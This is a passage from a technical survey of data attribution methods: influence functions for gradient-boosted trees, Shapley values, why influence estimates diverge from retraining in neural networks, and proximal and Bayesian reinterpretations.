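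*Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) introduced a much faster method called BoostIn. It goes through the trees in training order and uses only those in which the training example and the query share a leaf. For each of these trees, it estimates how much the example changed the leaf's value and how much this changed the query's loss at that stage, then adds up the results. It ignores effects that spread from one tree to the next.

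Brophy and colleagues compared eight methods on 22 datasets with four popular software libraries, but ran LeafRefit and LeafInfluence on only the 13 smaller datasets because they were too slow for the rest. In one test, they removed the 0.1% to 2% of training examples that each method ranked as most helpful to a query, retrained, and measured the rise in the query's loss. LeafRefit did best on average, with BoostIn and LeafInfluence close behind. In the other four tests, they changed the labels of influential examples to a chosen value, removed or randomly relabelled the examples that mattered most for a whole set of queries, and looked for mislabelled data. BoostIn was generally the best or tied for best, except when labels were changed to a chosen value. It was also over 10,000 times faster than LeafInfluence, which took longer than retraining the model without each example in turn.

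Even leave-one-out retraining was only slightly better than random at choosing groups to remove. It found the single most influential example, but on average, removing its top two examples raised the query's loss less than removing only the top one. The four-point tree shows how this can happen. Removing either the first or the last point changes the prediction at x = 2 from 2 to 5, but removing both changes it only to 4. An estimate that holds the split fixed also gives 4 for the pair, although it is wrong for each point separately.

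Brophy and colleagues conclude that changes in tree structure act as noise when someone chooses a group of training examples by their individual effects, while methods that hold the structure fixed focus on examples similar to the query. These methods can therefore be good at choosing a group to remove even when they poorly predict the effect of removing a single example.

In later work on trees, *AXIL* (Geertsema and Lu, 2023) shows that with the splits fixed, each prediction of a boosted model trained on squared error is exactly a weighted sum of the training targets. In the four-point tree, the prediction at x = 2 is half of 0 plus half of 4, and the other two points have zero weight. Each weight is how much the prediction would rise if that example's target rose by one unit and the splits stayed the same. Geertsema and Lu state that this is not a leave-one-out effect.

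The weights nevertheless do well in removal tests. In the 2026 version of their paper, Geertsema and Lu removed up to 2% of the training examples, chosen by the size of their weights, and retrained the model. On 14 of 20 regression datasets, this changed predictions more than removing examples chosen by BoostIn or the other methods they tested, and on four more it was statistically tied for best. The test somewhat favours their method because it measures changes in the prediction, while BoostIn estimates changes in the loss. Their exact result does not extend to boosted classifiers trained with the usual log loss.

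Trees can also be designed so that training examples can be removed exactly with less computation. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes one such design for two-class problems, Brophy and Lowd's DaRE forests. These use random splits near the top of each tree and store statistics at every split, so removing an example doesn't require retraining everything. The deletion is still exact, and it doesn't assume that the tree structure stays fixed.

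### When the outcome itself jumps

Even when a model is smooth, the outcome people care about may not be. Suppose a bank approves a loan when a model gives at least a 50% probability of repayment. If removing a training example lowers one applicant's probability from 70% to 68%, the decision stays the same. The derivative of the decision is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist, so an influence function would give every training example a score of zero for this applicant. Accuracy has the same problem because it averages right-or-wrong outcomes.

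The usual solution is to estimate the effect on a smooth stand-in for the decision, such as the loss or the logit margin, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. The margin is positive when p is above 50% and negative when it is below, so in a two-class problem, its sign shows whether the decision is right.

The choice of stand-in can change which effects look large. The table below compares two possible drops in p, using −log p as the loss.

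| Probability of the correct class | Change in loss | Change in logit margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.90 | +0.095 | −2.40 | Still right |
| 0.51 to 0.49 | +0.040 | −0.08 | Becomes wrong |

The first drop is 2.4 times as large as the second when measured by the loss and 30 times as large when measured by the margin, but only the second changes the decision. These stand-ins measure how far an example pushes the model, but the decision also depends on how close the model already was to the threshold.

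Adding the estimated change to the current margin can predict whether a decision will flip, but only if the size of the estimate is right. At p = 0.7 the margin is 0.85. If an influence function predicts a change of −0.5, the margin should fall to 0.35 and the decision should stay the same. But if high leverage makes the true change twice as large, the margin falls to −0.15 and the decision flips.

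The best method sometimes depends on the measure used. When Brophy and colleagues removed influential examples for a whole set of queries, BoostIn and a simplified version of LeafInfluence did best on loss, accuracy and AUC (a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones). When they randomly changed labels instead, BoostIn clearly did best on loss, but on accuracy and AUC it shared the lead with a method that measures only how similarly the trees treat two examples.

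### Methods that need no derivatives

Retraining works for any model and any outcome, including those that change abruptly. Leave-one-out retraining needs a new run for every example, but other methods use the same runs for all examples. One method trains many models on random subsets of the data, then compares the query's average loss between models trained with and without each example. Datamodels, which *Concept Influence* (2026) describes, use similar runs to fit a second model that predicts the output from which examples are in the subset.

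Subset methods measure an example's average effect when other data are also missing. This can reveal the influence of duplicated examples, because some random subsets will contain only one of the copies.

Data Shapley values take this idea further by averaging over subsets of every size. They come from a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For n training examples in a dataset D, the value of example i is

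$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{L(\text{query}; S) - L(\text{query}; S \cup \{i\})}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where L(query; S) is the query's loss after training on the subset S. The denominator is the number of subsets of that size, so every size counts equally. Suppose the loss is 1 without either of two identical examples and 0 with one or both. Each has a leave-one-out effect of 0, but a Shapley value of 0.5, so together they account for the whole improvement.

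Retraining takes a lot of computation. Exact Shapley values require a model for every subset, or 32 models for five examples and over a million for 20, so in practice they have to be approximated. Training on random subsets takes less computation, but the results are noisy. Brophy and colleagues trained 4,000 models on 70% of the data each, so about 2,800 models included any given example and 1,200 did not. The difference in the query's average loss between the two groups then has a standard error of about 3.5% of the loss's standard deviation across models. Smaller effects are hard to detect, and halving the error takes four times as many models. Subset retraining did well on their smaller datasets, but its relative performance fell when they included larger ones.

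Precisely measuring the effect of removing a single example also takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes 2,550 runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 text sequences from a training set of 1,024, because each removal was repeated with 50 random seeds. *STRIDE* (2026) tries to reduce the number of measurements by assuming that only a few training examples matter for any one query. If that is true, compressive sensing, a signal-processing technique, can recover the individual effects from fewer subset measurements than there are examples.

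Even a few thousand full training runs are unaffordable for large language models. Training Olmo 3 cost an estimated $2.75 million, so training 4,000 such models would cost $11 billion.

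## Why do the estimates disagree with retraining in neural networks?

In neural networks, influence estimates often fail to predict the effect of retraining, mainly because retraining changes more than the data. A network retrained from scratch can end up with quite different parameters, and a network that is trained for longer keeps changing even if no example is removed. Random variation between runs can also be larger than the effect of removing a single example. The straight-line approximation, which causes the errors in simple models, usually contributes much less to the disagreement.

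The early evidence was encouraging. Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 between the estimates and retraining for a network that violated two of the formula's assumptions. Training had not reached a minimum after 500,000 steps, and the loss did not curve upwards in every direction. They dealt with the curvature by damping, which means adding a small positive number (here 0.01) to the Hessian's diagonal so that it can be inverted.

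Other features of the test made the estimates more likely to match retraining. The network had about two training images per parameter, while many modern networks have more parameters than examples. Besides testing only the top-scoring images, Koh and Liang retrained the network from its existing parameters (a warm start). Retraining from random parameters (a cold start) makes the network more likely to reach a different solution.

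### Larger networks and other queries

Basu, Pope and Feizi, in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the agreement holds more widely. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, because it needs only a small network, whose Hessian can be inverted exactly. They trained the network for 60,000 steps and used the test flower with the highest loss as the query. They then removed training flowers one at a time, trained for 7,500 more steps from a warm start after each removal, and compared the results with the estimates for the top-scoring sixth of the flowers.

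The Spearman correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so the estimate needed damping of 0.001, and the estimated parameter changes were much further from the real ones. Weight decay and damping both add curvature, but weight decay adds it to the training loss and so restrains both retraining and the estimate, while damping changes only the estimate.

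The estimates agreed less with retraining in larger networks. The correlation between the two fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the width (the number of units in the layer) grew from 8 to 50, and it also fell as the number of layers increased. The sharpest curvature of the loss increased with depth, which may make the straight-line approximation less accurate. In one deeper network, increasing the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

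They also repeated Koh and Liang's digit experiment with a network of about the same size. For the 100 top-scoring images, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.92 to 0.38 depending on the query, so a test on one query can be misleading. The correlations were much lower for 100 images from around the 30th percentile of scores. Some drop is expected, because these images had similar scores, and a correlation falls when the effects hardly vary, even if the errors are no larger. Still, good results for the top-scoring images are little evidence that the estimates are accurate for the rest.

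The next test used standard image networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos. The table shows Spearman correlations for the query with the highest loss and its 40 top-scoring training images. The number in each network's name is its number of layers.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | not tested | not tested |
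| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The estimates mostly correlate less with retraining in deeper networks. Weight decay does not always raise the correlation, and on CIFAR-10, three of the five networks had higher correlations without it. Each correlation comes from a single query, so small differences in the table mean little.

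On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photos, even the retraining results were unreliable. Basu, Pope and Feizi trained a network with 25.5 million parameters, chose two queries at random, and removed each query's 50 top-scoring photos one at a time, training for two more epochs (passes through the data) after each removal. The correlations between the estimates and the resulting changes in loss were all below 0.15. When they trained the original network for two more epochs without removing any photos, the loss on one query fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one photo in 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss by anywhere near 0.679, so the retraining results mostly measured the effect of the extra training.

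### Is retraining a fair test?

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argue that the testing procedure may produce the apparent fragility. They ran the Iris experiment 50 times with different random starting parameters and found that neither width nor depth had a statistically significant effect on the correlation. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

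This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer after each removal and calculated influence only for it. With the other layers frozen, the last layer is a logistic regression on fixed features, so it lacks the separate minima that make whole networks difficult. The experiment therefore cannot show how width and depth affect the estimates when the whole network is retrained. The two studies also agree about larger networks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues found a significant correlation only for a small fully connected network, and it fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

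Their criticisms of the procedure are more persuasive. They show two sets of results with the same Spearman correlation, about 0.85, even though the estimated and true effects match closely apart from their scale in one set and differ considerably in the other. They also tracked the query's loss during retraining. It settled smoothly in the Iris network but jumped around in an MNIST network, which suggests that the MNIST network's parameters were leaving the valley where training had ended, contrary to the assumption behind influence functions.

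The retraining results can also vary greatly between runs. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan and Søgaard, 2021) trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 1,000 images. It measured each training image's leave-one-out effect on 200 test images and calculated influence scores with an exact inverse Hessian. It then repeated this with networks that differed in only one respect. The table shows the average Pearson correlations between the results from pairs of networks.

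| What differed | Leave-one-out effects | Influence scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting parameters | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Order of the training data | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Batch size (examples per training step) | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The lists of top-scoring images had a bit more in common. The top tenths for two networks shared 17% to 27% of their images when ranked by leave-one-out effects and 26% to 33% when ranked by influence scores, compared with 10% by chance. But most images in one network's top tenth were still missing from the other's.

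Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose. Two networks may rely on different examples, so a score that explains one network need not explain the other. But someone who wants to remove harmful data before the next training run needs scores that also hold for the new network. Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend averaging the scores over several trained models. Stability alone isn't enough, because the most stable methods in their comparison, including one that measures the angle between two examples' gradients, were the worst at finding examples that an attacker had planted.

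Random variation between training runs can make even perfect estimates disagree with retraining. Suppose that the query's loss varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the true effects of removing different examples have a standard deviation of 0.001. Perfect estimates of those effects would then have a correlation of only about 0.01 with the results of single retrainings. Measuring one example's effect with a standard error of 0.0005 would take 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it.

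Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". When they compared the spread of outcomes over many runs instead of single runs, common attribution methods approximated the effect of removing one example well. A low correlation with single retrainings is thus weak evidence against influence functions, though some differences between retraining and the estimate would remain even without noise.

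### Five differences between the estimate and retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured these differences separately. They first trained a network on all the data. Then, for each of 20 randomly chosen training examples, they computed six versions of the network without that example. The first version came from cold-start retraining and the last from the influence function, and each version in between brought the procedure one change closer to the influence function. They measured the effect of each change as the average distance, over the training inputs, between the outputs of the versions before and after it.

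The table gives the distances for ResNet-20, an image network trained on a tenth of MNIST, and for a small two-layer transformer language model trained on a standard collection of English text. The numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Difference | What changes | ResNet-20 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Retraining continues from the trained parameters instead of starting again | 4.43 | 57.9 |
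| Proximity | A penalty keeps the parameters near their trained values | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence | A new objective treats the trained parameters as already optimal | 4.94 | 61.7 |
| Linearisation | A straight-line approximation replaces the network's actual response | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| Solver | An approximate method inverts the Hessian | 0.002 | 3.3 |

Warm start, proximity and non-convergence account for almost all the discrepancy in both networks. Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in fully connected networks, an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) and other image networks, although the proximity difference was tiny in a few of these. In logistic regression, all five differences were close to zero. Bae and colleagues call the three differences that were large in neural networks "gaps" instead of errors, because each comes from asking a different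 question about the missing example.

The effect of removing a training example can depend on whether retraining starts from the trained parameters (a warm start) or from the original initialization (a cold start). Suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0, and two training examples. The model fits the first example perfectly when *a* + *b* = 2 and the second when *a* − *b* = 2, so training on both gives *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. If the second example is then removed, retraining from a warm start changes nothing, because the model already fits the first example perfectly. Retraining from a cold start raises *a* and *b* equally until both are 1. A prediction equal to *a* therefore stays at 2 with a warm start but falls to 1 with a cold start.

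In networks with more parameters than examples, many settings of the parameters fit the data equally well, and the starting point helps determine which one training finds. An example that the model fits perfectly has a gradient of zero, so its influence score is also zero. This matches the result of retraining from a warm start, which begins at the already trained parameters.

Basu, Pope and Feizi concluded that warm starts were a good substitute for cold ones, since the two led to similar parameters and similar correlations, but Bae and colleagues found large differences between warm and cold starts in most of their networks. Both results could be right for the networks they tested, because the starting point matters little when the loss has one clear minimum and a lot when it has many.

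People often stop training a network before it converges to a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. If they then remove an example and retrain from a warm start, the change in the prediction includes the effect of continued training as well as the effect of removing the example. Suppose someone stops training the newborn model when it predicts 3.4 kg, though it would predict 3.6 kg if fully trained. If they remove the 3.6 kg baby and continue training, the prediction rises by 0.2 kg, even though removing that baby has no effect on the fully trained model.

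In the newborn model this extra shift is the same for every baby, so a correlation would not reveal it. In neural networks the shift does not cancel as fully. Bae and colleagues tried to correct for it by running the extra training twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and taking the difference between the results. For four fully connected networks, this raised the Pearson correlation with the influence estimates from a range of 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92. The ImageNet experiment had no such correction, which may explain some of its poor results.

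**Linearisation and solver error.** Linearisation error was small because removing one example among thousands hardly changes the parameters when a penalty keeps them near their old values, but it rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed a large share of the data. Solver error, which comes from the approximate inversion methods that large networks need, was also small in these tests. The five parts do not include the chain-rule step from the network to the query's loss, which *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) lists as a separate approximation.

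### How damping changes the question

The proximity gap comes from damping. Damping is added because the matrix may have no inverse, but it can also change the scores greatly. The table shows how damping of 0.01 changes the inverse curvature in different directions.

| Curvature | Inverse | Inverse with damping of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99 |
| −0.005 | −200 | 200 |

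Damping of 0.01 hardly changes the estimated movement of the parameters in directions where the curvature is large. But in a nearly flat direction with a curvature of 0.0001, it makes the inverse, and so the estimated movement, about 100 times smaller. Where the loss curves slightly downwards, damping reverses the sign of the estimated movement if it is large enough to make the curvature positive. Damping of 0.01 would not be enough for a curvature of −0.02.

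Damping is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. With damping λ, the influence function approximates the parameters that minimise

$$R(\theta) - \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2$$

The first two terms are the training loss without example z, and the third grows with the square of the distance from the trained parameters θ̂. Repeating the derivation of the influence function with this extra term gives

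$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{n}\,(H + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Ordinary retraining has no damping penalty, so it can move the parameters a long way in flat directions, while the damped estimate barely moves them. Bae and colleagues compare the penalty to stopping retraining early, since a network that takes only a few steps from its trained parameters also cannot move far in flat directions.

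This also helps explain why scores can be so sensitive to damping. Reducing the damping from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the inverse from 99 to 909 in the direction with a curvature of 0.0001, but leaves it at almost 1 in the direction with a curvature of 1. Examples whose gradients point in flat directions can then move far up the ranking. Karthikeyan and Søgaard saw large changes in scores from small changes in damping, even though they inverted the Hessian exactly.

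Differences in damping can also look like differences between methods. Koh and Liang reported that one method of approximating the inverse Hessian was more accurate than another. Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which applied different amounts of damping to the two methods.

No single amount of damping minimises every error. More damping reduces linearisation and solver error, because the parameters move less and the matrix is easier to invert, but it widens the proximity gap. Testing damping values against retraining would require the computation that influence functions are meant to avoid, which *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) identifies as a particular obstacle to tuning attribution methods.

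### How far apart the results are

Bae and colleagues also compared the estimated changes in the query's loss with the results of both kinds of retraining. The table below covers networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, then the Spearman correlation.

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55, 0.01 | 0.22, 0.35 |
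| LeNet | −0.19, 0.12 | 0.32, 0.25 |
| AlexNet | −0.16, −0.08 | 0.51, 0.58 |
| VGG13 | 0.45, −0.07 | −0.28, −0.51 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09, −0.06 | 0.02, 0.09 |

Compared with cold-start retraining, the estimates ranked the examples no better than guessing would. Warm starts gave higher correlations in three networks, but not in VGG13 or ResNet-20. With only 20 removed examples, a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 is compatible with no relationship, so most of the differences between networks may be due to chance. One network's correlation of −0.55 probably reflects one or two extreme examples, since its rank correlation is 0.01. The same estimates had Pearson correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which is the result of removing an example's contribution while keeping the model close to its present predictions and parameters.

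The contrast with Koh and Liang's 0.86 is less surprising given how the tests differed. Bae and colleagues removed random examples, most of which probably had tiny effects, while Koh and Liang removed the top-scoring ones. The fully connected network also had about 1.9 million parameters for some 6,000 images, or roughly 300 per image, so retraining from a cold start could easily reach a different solution.

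### What narrows the gap

In a fully connected network, Bae and colleagues found that longer training reduced the non-convergence gap and that stronger weight decay reduced all five differences. Wider networks had less linearisation error, which fits earlier findings that very wide networks behave more like linear models. Unlike Basu, Pope and Feizi, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with depth. The effects of network size therefore remain unsettled, but both studies support the benefit of weight decay, despite the exceptions on CIFAR-10.

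*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) gives broadly the same diagnosis, naming the warm-start assumption and non-convergence as two large sources of error. It notes that ensembling (combining scores from several separately trained models) can help with the warm-start problem. Ensembling takes several training runs, but far fewer than retraining without each example in turn.

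Mlodozeniec and colleagues also justified the formula without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. Their proof uses *unrolled differentiation*, which follows a training run step by step to calculate how a small change in one example's weight would alter the final parameters. As training continues with shrinking steps and settles into a local minimum, this calculated change converges to the influence function, apart from movement in completely flat directions. The proof needs some further conditions, such as the example's own gradient having no component in those flat directions. In a small regression network, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training.

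However, the result concerns small changes in weight, and removing an example completely can have a different effect. In the two-parameter model, training from scratch ends at *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 as long as the second example has any weight. The solution jumps to *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 only when that weight is exactly zero. The influence function therefore correctly predicts the effect of any partial reduction in the example's weight, but not the effect of removing it.

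## What do the scores measure if not the effect of removal?

Influence scores for a neural network often fail to match the results of retraining, but they still work well enough for some tasks, such as finding mislabelled data. They may therefore be decent estimates of something else. Researchers have proposed several candidates, and the choice between them depends largely on what the user wants to know.

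### Removing an example while holding the model in place

Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which is the θ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta, \hat\theta) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2$$

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions on the training data. D is a Bregman divergence, which is the amount by which the loss exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from the current prediction. For a new prediction y, a current prediction ŷ and a target t, it is

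$$L(y, t) - L(\hat y, t) - \nabla L(\hat y, t)^\top (y - \hat y)$$

With squared error this simplifies to (y − ŷ)², which doesn't contain the true target, so the term trains the model to repeat its own predictions. The second term of the PBRF pushes up the loss on the example z, which cancels the example's contribution to training. The third is the damping penalty from the previous section.

Because the first term is already at its minimum, the PBRF doesn't include the effect of further training. In the earlier example of a newborn model stopped at 3.4 kg, removing the 3.6 kg baby and training to the end raises the prediction to 3.6. The undamped PBRF instead lowers it from 3.4 to 3.35, because that baby was raising it. The influence function gives 3.36. The PBRF is the better measure of how the baby was affecting the half-trained model, and Bae and colleagues make the same argument for neural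 networks. If the newborn model has fully converged, the undamped PBRF and retraining give identical results.

The table shows how well influence estimates matched the PBRF in the five MNIST networks whose estimates mostly failed to match retraining. The correlations are for changes in the query's loss.

| Network | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (multilayer perceptron) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
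| LeNet | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The agreement is much better than with retraining, though the rankings are less accurate than the Pearson correlations suggest. In LeNet, a few large effects probably account for most of the 0.93 correlation. Each correlation is based on only 20 removed examples.

Influence functions match the PBRF partly by design. Bae and colleagues defined the PBRF to include the damping and unfinished training that separate influence functions from retraining, so the comparison tests only the linear approximation and the method of inverting the Hessian. A good match is evidence that influence functions estimate the PBRF well, but it does not show whether the PBRF is useful.

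The PBRF might be useful to someone looking for mislabelled data, because it measures how far a wrongly labelled image pulls the trained model away from what the other images support. *If influence functions are not approximating leave one out*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test by Bae and colleagues in which 10% of MNIST labels were wrong. They ranked the images by their influence on their own loss, and the top tenth of the ranking contained about 60% of the mislabelled images, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

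The PBRF is less suitable for explaining how a model came to behave as it does. A commenter on the post objects that learning an example and later unlearning it is not the same as never having seen it. The two-parameter model from the previous section shows the difference. The PBRF without the second example leaves the parameters at *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, which still contain what the model learned from that example, while a model that never saw it ends at *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.

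In a similar exchange under another LessWrong post, *Influence functions why what and how*, a reader asked why anyone interpreting a model should care about the PBRF's objective when they are really interested in retraining. The reply was that the PBRF would indeed miss a sudden change set off by some data early in training, but that the scores could still indicate what kind of information the model extracts from data of a certain type. This weaker use gives little support for paying data owners according to their scores, since payment presumably depends on what the model would have been without their data.

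### Predictions that fade during training

The PBRF describes a model that stays close to its current parameters. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa et al., 2023) examines how an estimate's accuracy changes as training continues. It considers five assumptions behind influence functions, which concern convexity, numerical stability, the path of training and the divergence of parameters. It concludes that most of these can be dealt with, but that divergence limits how far ahead in training the scores can predict.

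To see why, imagine two training runs that start from the same parameters and use the same data in the same order, except that one run gives a single example slightly more weight. Let δ be the small gap between their parameters. Apart from the direct push from the reweighted example, each step of size η changes the gap to about

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t$$

where H_t is the Hessian at that step. Where the loss curves upwards, the gap shrinks. Where it curves downwards, the gap grows. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of −0.5, it grows by 5% a step, which makes it about 130 times as large after 100 steps. By then the two runs may be in regions with quite different gradients, and a straight-line estimate made at the start has little to do with the outcome.

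Schioppa and colleagues prove a bound on this divergence that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The bound covers only the worst case, but they also illustrate how influence fades during training with BERT, a language model from 2018, and ResNet, an image network.

An estimate that is valid only for a short stretch of training can still help to repair a model. Schioppa and colleagues found that they could correct wrong predictions, without retraining from scratch, by training the finished model on influential examples for a few more steps. This is weak evidence that those examples caused the model's original behaviour, because a few steps on other examples that resemble the query might have corrected the errors too.

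### A shift in the distribution of models

If small differences grow exponentially, predicting the exact result of one training run may be hopeless, but predicting the average result could be easier. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat a trained model as one draw from a distribution of possible models. Attribution then means estimating how that distribution changes when an example is removed. Possible measures include the change in the mean or variance of the loss, and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

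Fixing the random seed makes training give the same result every time, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues give two reasons why this doesn't help much. First, training can be chaotic, so even a tiny change in the data can send it to a different region of the parameter space. Second, removing an example shifts the data that come after it. If each batch holds 100 examples and the tenth is removed, every later example moves up one place, so every batch changes slightly.

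Their proof that unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function rests on how an example's effect builds up from step to step. Let r be the rate at which the parameters change as the weight of z is reduced. For training on all the data at once, r follows the equation

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\, r_t + \eta\, \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

The first part is the gap equation from above, and the second is the new push that z gives at each step. If training settles at a minimum, H and the gradient stop changing. Setting r_{t+1} equal to r_t then gives Hr = ∇L(z), or

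$$r = H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

which is the influence function.

In the newborn model, for example, the curvature at 3.6 kg is 2 and the 5 kg baby's gradient is −2.8. With a step size of 0.1 and r starting at 0, r is −0.28 after one step, −0.50 after two and −1.25 after ten, and it approaches −1.4. Dividing −1.4 by the number of babies, five, gives −0.28 kg, which equals the influence function's estimate.

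The argument works even if the loss has many valleys, as long as each run ends in one where the loss curves upward in every direction that matters. The proof also covers training on random batches if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, because the noise then averages out. One can approximate the distribution of models trained without z by taking several models trained on all the data and adding to each the shift that its own influence function predicts.

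According to Mlodozeniec and colleagues, r grows without limit if training stops at a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction. It also grows without limit if z has a gradient in a completely flat direction, because r then increases by the same amount at every step and nothing shrinks it. The theorem therefore rules out such gradients. Even without such gradients, the component of r in the flat directions, which the influence function leaves out, can depend on the whole history of training. In a network that predicts the strength of concrete, this component had almost no effect on the predictions.

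The shifts also don't capture changes in which valley training ends in. Suppose that 60% of runs end in one valley and 40% in another when z is in the data, but the split is even without it. Each model's influence function describes movement only within the valley where that model ended, so adding the shifts leaves the split at 60 to 40. If an example matters mainly because it affects which kind of solution training finds, its influence scores can miss most of its effect.

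The experiments are encouraging for smaller changes. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose images whose removal should make a network's results vary less between runs, and retraining without them confirmed this. These images were different from the ones that most changed the average result. In the later version of their paper, influence functions also did better on practical tasks when predicting a distribution of outcomes than when predicting the outcome for a fixed seed. One of these tasks was pruning an image model's training data, which means discarding the less useful examples.

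This approach suits someone who is about to train a new model and wants to know how a change in the data will usually affect it. It is less useful for explaining a decision by a particular model already in use, because the average over other possible models may not apply to that one.

### Covariance instead of an inverse Hessian

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, also use a distribution of models, but they generate it around a model that has already been trained. They give every setting of the parameters a probability proportional to

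$$\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2\right)$$

Settings that fit the training data well are more probable, and so are settings close to the trained parameters. The number γ controls how close they have to be. With a positive score again meaning that the example helped, the Bayesian influence score is

$$\text{Cov}\left(L(z, \theta),\; L(\text{query}, \theta)\right)$$

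If the settings that have high loss on z also tend to have high loss on the query, the covariance is positive. Removing z would make those settings more probable and so raise the query's average loss. The formula contains no Hessian, so it applies even when the Hessian has no inverse.

The covariance is still closely related to the classical formula. Kreer and colleagues show that if the distribution is approximately a bell curve around the trained parameters, the largest term in the covariance is the damped influence function, with γ as the damping. The remaining terms include one from the curvature of the two losses.

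That contribution slightly changes what the score measures. In the newborn model, with γ at zero, θ has a mean of 3.6 and a variance of 0.1, and the Bayesian score for each baby is the classical score plus 0.02. The 3.6 kg baby therefore scores 0.02, although removing it leaves the best prediction unchanged. Removing a baby widens the range of plausible predictions, which raises the query's *average* loss. The extra 0.02 is an estimate of that rise. Someone interested only in the single best model would not want to include it.

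For a neural network, nobody can calculate the covariance exactly. Kreer and colleagues estimate it by taking ordinary training steps with added random noise and a pull back towards the trained parameters. They record the loss on every training example and query as the parameters change, and calculate how the losses vary together.

Kreer and colleagues compared the Bayesian scores with those from EK-FAC, a leading approximation for classical influence functions in large networks. In one test, they retrained an image network on many random subsets of CIFAR-10 and correlated the predicted losses on the queries with the actual ones. The Bayesian scores were about as accurate as EK-FAC's. They were slightly better when they covered a small set of training images and slightly worse when they covered a larger set, although that second difference was within the margin of error. For a language model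 with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian scores did worse than EK-FAC's, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling.

Which method was faster depended on the size of the model. EK-FAC was about five times as fast as the Bayesian method on the image network, which has roughly two million parameters. On the largest language models timed, the Bayesian method was about 100 times as fast, partly because EK-FAC needs a lot of preparatory work before it can score anything. But this test used only 400 training sequences and 18 queries. The Bayesian method has to process every example and query again for each sample of the parameters, so its advantage would shrink with more data. Retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so nobody checked whether the faster scores were also accurate.

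Sampling is the weakest part of the method. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that the noisy steps may not draw from the intended distribution. They also have no rigorous way to choose γ or a second setting, the inverse temperature, which controls how strongly the training loss restricts the samples. Both settings are part of the score's definition, so changing either one changes what the score measures, much as changing the damping does for a classical influence function.

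### Removing, down-weighting and replacing

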